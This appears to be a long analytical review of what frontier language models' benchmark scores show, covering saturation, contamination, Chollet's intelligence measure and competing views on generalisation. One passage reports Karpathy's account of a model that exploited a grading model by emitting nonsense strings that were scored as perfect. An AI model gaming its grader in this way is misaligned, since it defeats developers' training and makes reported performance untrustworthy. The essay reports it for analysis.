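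Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high saturation index. Among the 14 properties recorded for each benchmark, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Part of the effect of size comes from the index's formula, since more questions mean a smaller error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers, and benchmarks in several languages had no clear advantage after adjusting for age.

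Keeping the test data private made no clear difference either. If leaked questions were the main reason for high scores, public benchmarks should have been more saturated than private ones, and they weren't. This gives the generality view only limited support, because just four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 14. The study also compares how close the leading models' scores are to each other, not how quickly those scores rose, so it can't establish that scores rise as fast on private benchmarks as on public ones.

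A benchmark can be among the 29 counted as saturated while models still fail much of it, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%. The count also depends on how the index treats benchmark size. It uses the square root of the number of questions to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14. With all 198 counted, the error falls to under four points and the index to 0.16, which is low. When all the benchmarks were scored using their full number of questions, their order stayed similar but only 18.3% of them remained in the same band.

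The rise in FrontierMath scores is therefore better evidence than the study does provide that models can solve problems they haven't seen. Those problems may still not be of a new kind, because a private problem may need only well-practised methods.

Akhtar and colleagues lean towards this reading of their own result, suggesting that repeated work on a fixed format brings models' scores together even when no questions leak. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, states in its slides that private test sets give no protection once developers know what sort of questions they contain. If that's right, a sceptic would also expect private benchmarks to saturate. Keeping the questions secret addresses the worry that models are recalling answers, but it does little to show that their ability carries over to other kinds of problem.

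### The record of failed predictions

Another argument for generality is that models have repeatedly done things that people predicted they would never do. Egg syntax gives the example of a prediction that no pure language model would be able to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", which models could soon do. Such predictions rested on the theory that models apply only shallow statistical patterns, and egg syntax argues that this theory stops being plausible after enough of the predictions fail.

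More careful forecasts have failed as well. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, doubted in mid-2024 that a language model would reach 80% on it within a year. About six months later, o3 did so at its most expensive setting. Epoch AI thought that some of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades, but hardly any lasted much more than a year. People who expected rapid progress were also surprised. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that his team hadn't expected anything like it so soon.

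Models now overcome some weaknesses within months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game they had struggled with half a year earlier. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with unexplained rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

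Pointing to a task that current models fail isn't enough to show a lasting gap, because many earlier gaps looked just as lasting before newer models closed them. A sceptic should also explain why this gap will outlast the next few models and, ideally, name a result that would change their mind.

When Chollet made his forecast, he added that if a model did reach 80%, one would have to look at how it got there. egg syntax accused him of trying to have it both ways, since he treated low scores on ARC as evidence that models lacked intelligence. Chollet's position is defensible, because a low score can rule out an ability, while a high one might come from heavy practice or from a search through possible answers that takes a lot of computation. But a test read this way can only count against the models, so anyone who takes this position needs to describe in advance a test on which success would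 count in the models' favour.

Inferring generality from the record is also difficult, because once a critic publishes a task that models fail, developers can train on tasks like it. In Epoch's contingent world, every gap would close soon after someone named it, and the history would look much as it does now. Telling the worlds apart requires knowing whether models improved on a task before anyone had prepared them for it, which outsiders usually can't find out. For example, OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained o1-preview, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the Blocksworld result came from practice on planning puzzles.

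The failed predictions were also mostly that models would never do something, or wouldn't do it soon. One success is enough to refute a "never", but not to show that models match people. O1-preview scored 52.8% on the disguised puzzles, which refuted the idea that models couldn't do them at all, but it still failed nearly half. These failed predictions are a good reason to expect today's gaps to close, possibly soon, but they don't show that the gaps have already closed.

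Some hadn't by the second half of 2026. In July, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and found that they struggled to. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

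## The case that the scores show knowledge and practised problem types

Sceptics argue that high scores show that a model knows a great deal and has practised the kinds of problem that exams contain, and that neither helps much with other kinds. This would explain why a model that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath still falls short of what Epoch AI wants from an employee. The argument doesn't depend on leaked answers, because a model could owe its score to knowledge and practice even if every test question were new to it.

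### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the most exact version of this view. It separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains new skills. Developers can produce skill without intelligence by building knowledge of the task into the system, as the programmers of chess computers did, or by supplying so much training data that hardly any situation is new. With enough examples, even a program that only looks up the closest stored case will do well at the task, though it will be useless at anything else. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, still warns that developers can "buy" skill in this way.

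For one task and one course of training, the core of Chollet's measure is:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are each a fraction of the information in the shortest program that does the task at a chosen level of skill. Priors are the part the system starts with, and experience is the part its training supplies. Generalisation difficulty is the part missing from the shortest program that solves the training problems. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over possible courses of training and a stated range of tasks.

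Suppose two learners both score 90% on an exam, and each started with 0.1 of the knowledge and skill it requires. Efficiency is what the practice problems left out, divided by the sum of what the learner started with and what training added. The first learner studied briefly. Training added 0.3 and the practice problems left out 0.6, so the efficiency is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second worked through thousands of similar papers, which added 0.9 and left out only 0.05, so the efficiency is 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.05. The first learner is therefore 30 times as efficient as the second.

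On this definition, a score on a practised task cannot settle the question, because it does not measure how much built-in knowledge and practice the system needed to reach it. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many new tasks. Those tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know the tasks in advance can work out how to do them and build that into the system. A fair comparison with people would also require both to have similar built-in knowledge and amounts of practice, and none of the four tests ensures this.

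Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, and outsiders don't know what the leading models trained on. The definition is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is also open to challenge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. I think another objection matters more for new kinds of problem, which is that a model that learned inefficiently can still be good at solving problems. It might need thousands of times more text than a person to learn algebra, but then learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does. Chollet's formula counts all relevant earlier learning against the model, so a low value wouldn't show that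 the model fails at new tasks.

### Why an exam may mean less for a machine

The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* uses the bar exam as an example. A person who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, because people need much the same understanding for the exam as for the job. A language model that passes has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it could advise a nervous client.

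The article applies this to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who kept only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% in early 2025, and about a year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%. The article interprets the rise as improvement on the kinds of question the exam contains. The exam's creators had cautioned that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence.

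Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check this, including predictive validity (how well scores forecast later performance) and convergent validity (how well they agree with other tests of the same ability). Exam designers make these checks on a particular human population, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a score from outside that population need not mean the same thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and nearly half offered no argument or evidence for their validity.

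Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, gives two reasons to doubt that high benchmark scores show general ability. Coaching people for part of an IQ test raises their scores on that part but makes those scores less predictive of how they will do on other tests, and developers can prepare a model far more thoroughly than any coach can prepare a person. Machines have also mastered many tasks that take intelligence in people, such as chess and Go, without becoming generally intelligent. Fodor argues that FrontierMath's problems may well require deep insight from a mathematician but not necessarily from a model, especially since only the final answer is graded.

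Fodor's evidence from GPQA is weaker. Experts did about four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, while language models did about equally well on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that models may rely on superficial heuristics. But the hardest questions were selected because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong, which partly explains the wider gap between the two groups. The models' similar scores on both sets do suggest that what makes a question hard for them differs from what makes it hard for people, but they don't show that the models' methods are superficial.

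The University of Sydney article overstates the difference between people and machines when it says that studying for a test builds understanding in people, whereas AI developers only make their models better at the specific test. Fodor's coaching example shows that narrow practice distorts people's scores too.

Researchers can also check validity on models directly, without borrowing assumptions from human exams. In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, which did something close to this, GPQA Diamond was among the best single indicators of how well a model does at games and programming. A model's exam score therefore measures more than performance on that exam. Researchers still have to establish how much more for each task, and most existing measurements cover tasks that developers train for.

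### Retrieving a method instead of inventing one

A model may only need to remember a solution that a person would have to invent. Steve Newman, who placed fourth in a major programming tournament in 2004, made this argument about o3 soon after its announcement, in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*.

Newman starts from the three scales on which Epoch AI rates FrontierMath problems. Background is the level of mathematical knowledge a problem requires. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours it would then take to work out the answer. The creativity rating is for an expert who doesn't already know the key ideas. If a key idea comes from a distant field, a specialist may need five hours to think of it, while a model that has learned that field's literature may only have to recognise that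 the idea applies. A model given many attempts can also try many ideas that turn out not to apply.

Newman guessed that o3 had reached 25% without much creativity. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, had reported that only about 10% of the problems models had solved were in the hardest tier. He said that most of those solutions, and many in the middle tier, came from "heuristic shortcuts". Newman asked what this meant but had not received an answer when he published. A shortcut might be to calculate a few small cases and extend the pattern without proving it.

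Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in December 2024. He had heard that some of FrontierMath's middle-tier problems needed specialised knowledge more than cleverness, so a mathematician with that knowledge would know at once what to do. He also suspected that o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles partly by trying many possible rules. He objected to the Codeforces rating because contests reward speed, but withdrew the objection after another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had tried to remove speed from the calculation.

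Byrnes acknowledged that search can make up for a lack of insight, as it did when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining 200 million positions a second. If AI systems surpass people at science with less insight and more searching, he wrote, people's greater insight will be small consolation. He doubted whether search would work outside small, closed domains such as chess, since it had failed in Go, where the possibilities multiply faster. Machines later mastered Go once they had learned which moves were worth examining, so the failure of plain search in a large domain doesn't rule out success by a system that combines search with learned judgement.

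Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, combining pieces of its training data. It may therefore produce a text that appears nowhere in that data, or garble one that does. On this account, the same process explains both a model's apparent creativity and its false statements.

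To test whether GPT-4 was planning or retrieving remembered answers, Kambhampati's group gave it planning puzzles disguised with unfamiliar names, including the block-stacking kind that o1-preview later attempted. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, although ordinary planning software can still solve puzzles with such names. Newman had found that familiar words could also mislead GPT-4, in a small experiment described in Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023). He altered the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage so that the cabbage had to cross first. GPT-4 kept taking the goat first, as in the classic solution, but solved the altered puzzle when Newman gave the three items made-up names. Both results fit a model that relies on remembered patterns, though matching invented words to the right pattern takes more than looking up an answer.

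GPT-4 is now an old model, and o1-preview's success on about half of the disguised block puzzles was much harder to explain as retrieval. Kambhampati's earlier argument, that extra training on planning problems merely turns planning into retrieval, could still explain it. He remains sceptical of reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that he calls their written working "mumblings", and that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether it reflects what happens inside the model. But a model could reach an answer by sound steps and describe them badly, so unreliable working isn't evidence of retrieval.

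### The statistical version

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the case in the language of statistics. A benchmark measures a model's average error on a sample of n questions:

R = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond means an average error of 0.04. That figure is a sound estimate of the error on further questions only if they come from the same distribution, so it doesn't guarantee low error on questions from a different one.

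Both sides can accept this much, which is standard theory. Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that the distribution will always change, because human life is non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from economics, a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.949.

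Anyone who knows the rules of that gamble can work out both figures, so a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems have no such simple rules. Even so, a model may work without a guarantee that it will, and people have no guarantee when circumstances change either. The argument also depends on the premise that people cope with unprecedented situations in a way no model can. Landgrebe and Smith assert that human brains respond adequately without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence, but the statistics don't establish this.

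They concede that flawed benchmarks can't show that a capability is absent. They call their conclusion "asymmetric" because it weakens the case for general intelligence in machines without being evidence against it.

### Experts have practised too

Kambhampati admits that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, is remembering an answer or working it out. His example is the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates who heard it, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

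*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason to solve the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. Researchers can't distinguish the two from accuracy alone, so Nwadike and colleagues want them to judge the model's written working, which is evidence that Kambhampati distrusts.

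Experienced mathematicians and programmers also rely on practised problem types. Olympiad competitors have solved thousands of practice problems, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Newman conceded in 2023 that he relies on learned patterns himself, and he claimed no fundamental difference between thinking and parroting. If practice disqualifies a model's success, it also disqualifies much of human expertise. Sceptics can answer that people need far less practice, which is Chollet's point about efficiency. They can also answer that people recover better when the patterns they have learned don't apply, which experiments can test.

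A related reply is that reasoning may consist of combining familiar steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a version of this, while denying that models understand anything in the full philosophical sense. Developers first train reasoning models to imitate the form of step-by-step work, then reward them for correct answers. The rewards can teach a model which combinations of steps work, including combinations that were not in its earlier training text.

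*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) supports the reply with theory and experiment. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a different kind of generalisation from pattern recognition, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Models trained only to predict the next token (piece of text) can learn to reason when their data has the structure of a de Bruijn graph, where each point is a short sequence linked to the sequences that overlap with it. A path through the graph can join short, familiar sequences into a long chain that never appeared whole in the training data.

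If models work like this, they can produce a new solution in which every step is familiar. The fact that a model has seen each method before therefore wouldn't show that it retrieved the answer. But combining familiar steps wouldn't be enough for a problem that needs a step no one has written down, and it's still unclear how well models choose among the enormous number of possible chains of steps.

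### What would count against the view

Some sceptics treat every success by a language model as further confirmation that models retrieve and don't reason. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model solved one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a reader of Marcus's newsletter called the result "yet another verification" of this view. The reader argued that if models could reason, they would have solved all the Erdős problems, a standard no mathematician meets. One anonymous comment is little evidence of what the best sceptics think, but it shows how the view becomes untestable if any problem a model solves is counted as familiar.

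AI researchers have long complained that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet's partial defence is that the critics were right each time, because the intelligence belonged to the engineers who built the chess program, for example, and not to the program. This is consistent, and his definition of intelligence also states in advance that a machine would have to learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people to count as intelligent.

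Other holders of the view could commit themselves in several ways:

- **Name the unfamiliar problems first.** A sceptic would choose them before any model attempts them, and state the highest score that retrieval could plausibly reach.
- **Predict a steeper fall than people's.** If people drop from 80% to 65% when a task becomes unfamiliar, the sceptic might predict that models with the same starting score drop below 50%.
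- **Predict the amount of practice.** On a new game, models should need many more attempts than people to reach the same standard.
- **Remove a method from the training data.** A developer could train a model without any text that describes a particular technique. If models only retrieve, this one should never find the technique, however long it works.

The last experiment would be the most direct but would probably take the most work, because a technique can appear under many names and in forms that are hard to recognise.

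A mathematics challenge called First Proof came close to the first. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right on a second set in June. But no sceptic had publicly predicted beforehand what score retrieval alone would produce.

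Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because a system beat every contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad on problems that were absent from its training material. They presumably mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way. To make that testable, they would have to say, before the next model is tested, which differences matter and whether the First Proof questions had them.

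## The case that ability is broad but follows the training data

Supporters of a middle view accept that models reason, and that practice on one kind of problem helps with others across the wide area that training covers. But they expect models to get worse outside that area faster than people do. If they are right, high scores on GPQA, Codeforces, AIME and FrontierMath predict little beyond how well a model will handle other problems with checkable answers. This pattern of ability is usually called "jagged", meaning that a model beats experts at some tasks and does worse than an ordinary person at others that look no harder.

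### Why ability would grow where the tests are

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, links the unevenness to automatic grading. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that AI improves fastest at tasks a model can practise. To practise a task, the model must be able to restart from the same point and make many attempts efficiently, and a program must be able to score each one. Running a company for ten years meets none of these conditions, but an AIME problem meets them all, because a computer can pose it thousands of times and check each answer against the correct whole number.

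In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the month before, Karpathy described how the practice works. The model makes, say, 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely in future. A common version of the method compares each attempt with the average for that problem:

advantage = reward − average reward

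With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward here is 0.03. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.97 and each wrong one −0.03, and training pushes the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all 100 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For the model to learn from a task, the task therefore has to be gradable and easy enough that the model sometimes succeeds.

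Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn, though better than what came before it. It rewards every step in a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, and gives only one number as feedback on a long piece of work. But a model trained this way can find solutions that no person has shown it, so he is not claiming that models merely retrieve what they have seen.

The big gains on the four tests came with this kind of training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came entirely from later stages of training, which used increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

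Developers can try replacing the answer key with a second model that grades the solutions. Karpathy told Patel about one attempt in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions started sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that had not appeared in the grading model's training and that it marked as certainly correct. Developers can train the grader to reject that string, but Karpathy expects further training to produce solutions that exploit another flaw in the grader.

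In a spring 2026 post that traeai reproduces, he added to this explanation that developers choose what to train on partly by how much revenue it could bring. He wanted to explain how one model could reorganise a 100,000-line program and also advise someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed. He was still not fully satisfied with his answer.

### How far practice carried over in a small model

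Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested part of this directly. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and reward. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on open-ended chat, with a reward model (a model trained to predict which replies people prefer) scoring its replies. The last column shows how often a judging model chose a copy's replies over those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

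| Training | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 14.3% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only 45% as much as training on chat did. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to close that gap. A model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on conversation. So far, these results match the middle view's prediction that training transfers widely among checkable tasks and more weakly beyond them.

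The chat-trained copy was trained without an answer key, yet it matched the other copy at programming and came within three points of it on the AIME. If ability grew only where a program can check the answer, this shouldn't have happened. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may favour correct reasoning. Another possibility is that both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities the model already had from its earlier training on text, which would fit their finding that about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks.

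Training on mathematics didn't change the score on GPQA Diamond. The chat-trained copy led by 11 of the 198 questions, which could be chance. Each training run took only about three hours on one machine, and transfer may work differently in models trained far more.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, argues most forcefully that people handle unfamiliar problems better than models do. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests when they might respond to a request to fix a bug by introducing a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that researchers choose training tasks with the tests in mind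 because they want good scores when they release a model.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations.

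Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. He argued more convincingly that people don't simply inherit their advantage over machines. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and walking, he said, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly too, he concludes that they have a better general way of learning, which he believes machines could also have.

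Sutskever's analogy shows that the same score can come from very different amounts of practice, and that we should expect the student who needed more practice to do worse elsewhere. He gave no measurement of how much worse, which is the main question here. He also moved between two claims, that models need more examples to learn and that they do worse on new tasks. As with Chollet's definition of intelligence, the first claim could be true without the second.

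In autumn 2025 Karpathy wrote nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from start to finish, and found AI agents little help. He had replaced a standard component that keeps several processors in step with his own routine, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. He told Patel that they were good at code that appears often on the internet but "not very good at code that has never been written before". By the following spring he said models could reorganise very large programs, so the example shows only where the limit was in 2025.

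### Where the gaps were in 2026

In a passage that Willison quoted, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was using the phrase "jagged AGI" by April 2025 to mean that o3 and a Google model were superhuman at many tasks and unreliable at others. In November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

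Mollick chose tasks from several fields. Fable turned a small light-up keyboard into a console with six games, although he knew of no public instructions for this. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and designed a service that would use agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming government projects. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before anyone could learn whether Fable could run the business.

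The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgment. He asked Fable for a fun online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This fits Karpathy's mechanism, since no program can check whether a course is fun. But this is one person's experience with tasks he picked, and Mollick admits he can't always tell a weakness in the model from a vague request.

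Epoch AI looked for weaknesses more systematically in May 2026, when it proposed replacement tests that drop at least one feature of the classic format, such as the restriction to text. In one experiment, its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed to finish the task in well under half an hour.

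That result doesn't fit the grading explanation so well, because a step number is as easy to check as an AIME answer. Automatic grading makes practice possible, but developers still have to provide it, and they may have trained less on pictures. That would be consistent with Karpathy's later point about revenue. Or visual reasoning may be harder for these models for some other reason.

Epoch also suspected that models learn less from playing a series of games than people do, though it called the evidence patchy. It was less worried about mistakes such as the car-wash advice, because they were getting harder to find, people make similar ones, and models had come close to the average person's score on SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions.

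The newest models were still somewhat uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed benchmark results in which Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, on some tests. Opus stayed slightly ahead on two tests of professional work in which a judge rates the finished product.

### If training keeps widening

Even if models can do only what they were trained to do, that may not matter much once training covers nearly everything people want done. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defended a more optimistic version of this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel. According to Summify's summary, he compared reinforcement learning to the early history of language models. The first models were trained on a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds. They began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from all over the internet.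 He expects the same to happen with practice tasks, which he thinks need to be broad enough for general ability to appear but don't need to cover every skill.

The difference between the middle view and the generality view would then matter much less in practice, because a customer who wants a contract checked doesn't care whether the model could also handle a task nobody has thought of.

Patel (2025) doubts that training can cover enough tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training course for every such detail. He reckons that a worker does a hundred things a day that need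 judgment and local knowledge. At that rate, a model whose training covered 95% of them would still face five a day that its training hadn't covered.

Training on a wide range of tasks might still fall far short of covering all of them. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, by next year, but that his median date for full automation is 2040.

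### If every gain needs new training

Sceptics can also object to the middle view. They can argue that a model that needs fresh practice for each skill has many skills but no general ability, whereas people don't rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel made this argument in December 2025 about the companies that build practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheets for AI developers. He wrote that the practice would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they can't.

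However, developers' spending on practice doesn't prove that models need it, since practice might be worthwhile even if they could manage without it. Training a model once gives every copy the skill, which is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools.

Patel chose robotics as the clearest sign of the missing ability. He argued that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with little training, while AI developers have to collect examples from a thousand homes. Eleven months later, in the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for the purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every skill needs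 its own training. But it doesn't show that Fable learns such tasks as readily as a person does, and only Anthropic knows how closely Fable's training tasks resembled them.

The argument depends on how much training in some fields improves a model's performance in a field that developers left out of the training. Yin and colleagues could measure this in a small model, but outsiders can't run the same experiment on the leading models.

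### What each view predicts

Some results count against only one of the three views. For example, if a model solves a famous open problem with a new idea, that counts against the view that scores reflect knowledge and practice, but the other two views both allow for it.

| Evidence | Scores show general ability | Scores show knowledge and practised problem types | Ability is broad but follows training |
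|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with training data | Removing near-copies of test problems from training barely lowers scores | Near-copies raise scores on that benchmark and do little for related ones | Near-copies help somewhat; practice also lifts other checkable benchmarks, but not distant tasks |
| Altered problems | Accuracy falls no more than people's does | Accuracy falls sharply when the practised method no longer works | New numbers or wording do little harm; a method far from training costs models more than people |
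| Unfamiliar games | Models learn new games in about as many attempts as people | Models need far more attempts, and training on one game helps little with the next | Models start well behind people, then improve quickly across similar games once developers train on some |
| Unsolved mathematics | Models solve problems in many fields, sometimes with new ideas | Solutions combine published methods or rely on long searches | Models solve many problems, sometimes with new ideas, because proofs can be checked; this predicts little about uncheckable work |
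| Professional work | Models match experienced staff who have the same information | Models do the textbook parts well and fail when a job departs from them | Models do well where results can be checked and trail people on judgment and local knowledge, except in work developers train for |

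## How much of the scores comes from problems like those in training

The three views differ on what would happen to the scores if a developer removed every near-copy of a test problem from the training data and retrained the model. No developer of a leading model is known to have done this. Researchers have searched an open model's training data for copies, measured how adding copies to small models' training data affects their scores, and tested leading models on problems too new for any copy to exist.

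### From exact copies to semantic duplicates

The first problem of the 2025 AIME is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that they found something similar online for eight of that year's 30 AIME problems. Most of the eight were easier problems. One resembles a question on Quora that asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The Quora question shares almost no wording with the exam problem, but a model that had learned to answer it would have little left to work out.

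In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test problem but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They counted an item as a duplicate if it set the same task, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the key insight. They call contamination by semantic duplicates soft contamination.

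Exact copies of benchmark problems also end up in training data. The same researchers found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo 3's developers had reported that its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They have since fixed the error.

### How researchers look for overlap

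Developers usually check for overlap by matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for any run of 13 words that a training document shared with a test item, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Neither method would catch the Quora page. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found for Codeforces problems. The best single filter, GPT-4's, removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, all the filters together removed 0.6% of the duplicates.

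Text matching and similar methods require the training data, which most companies keep secret. Researchers can instead hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with 513 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They covered one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. Six models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time on average, though a model that had never seen the question would have little basis for doing so.

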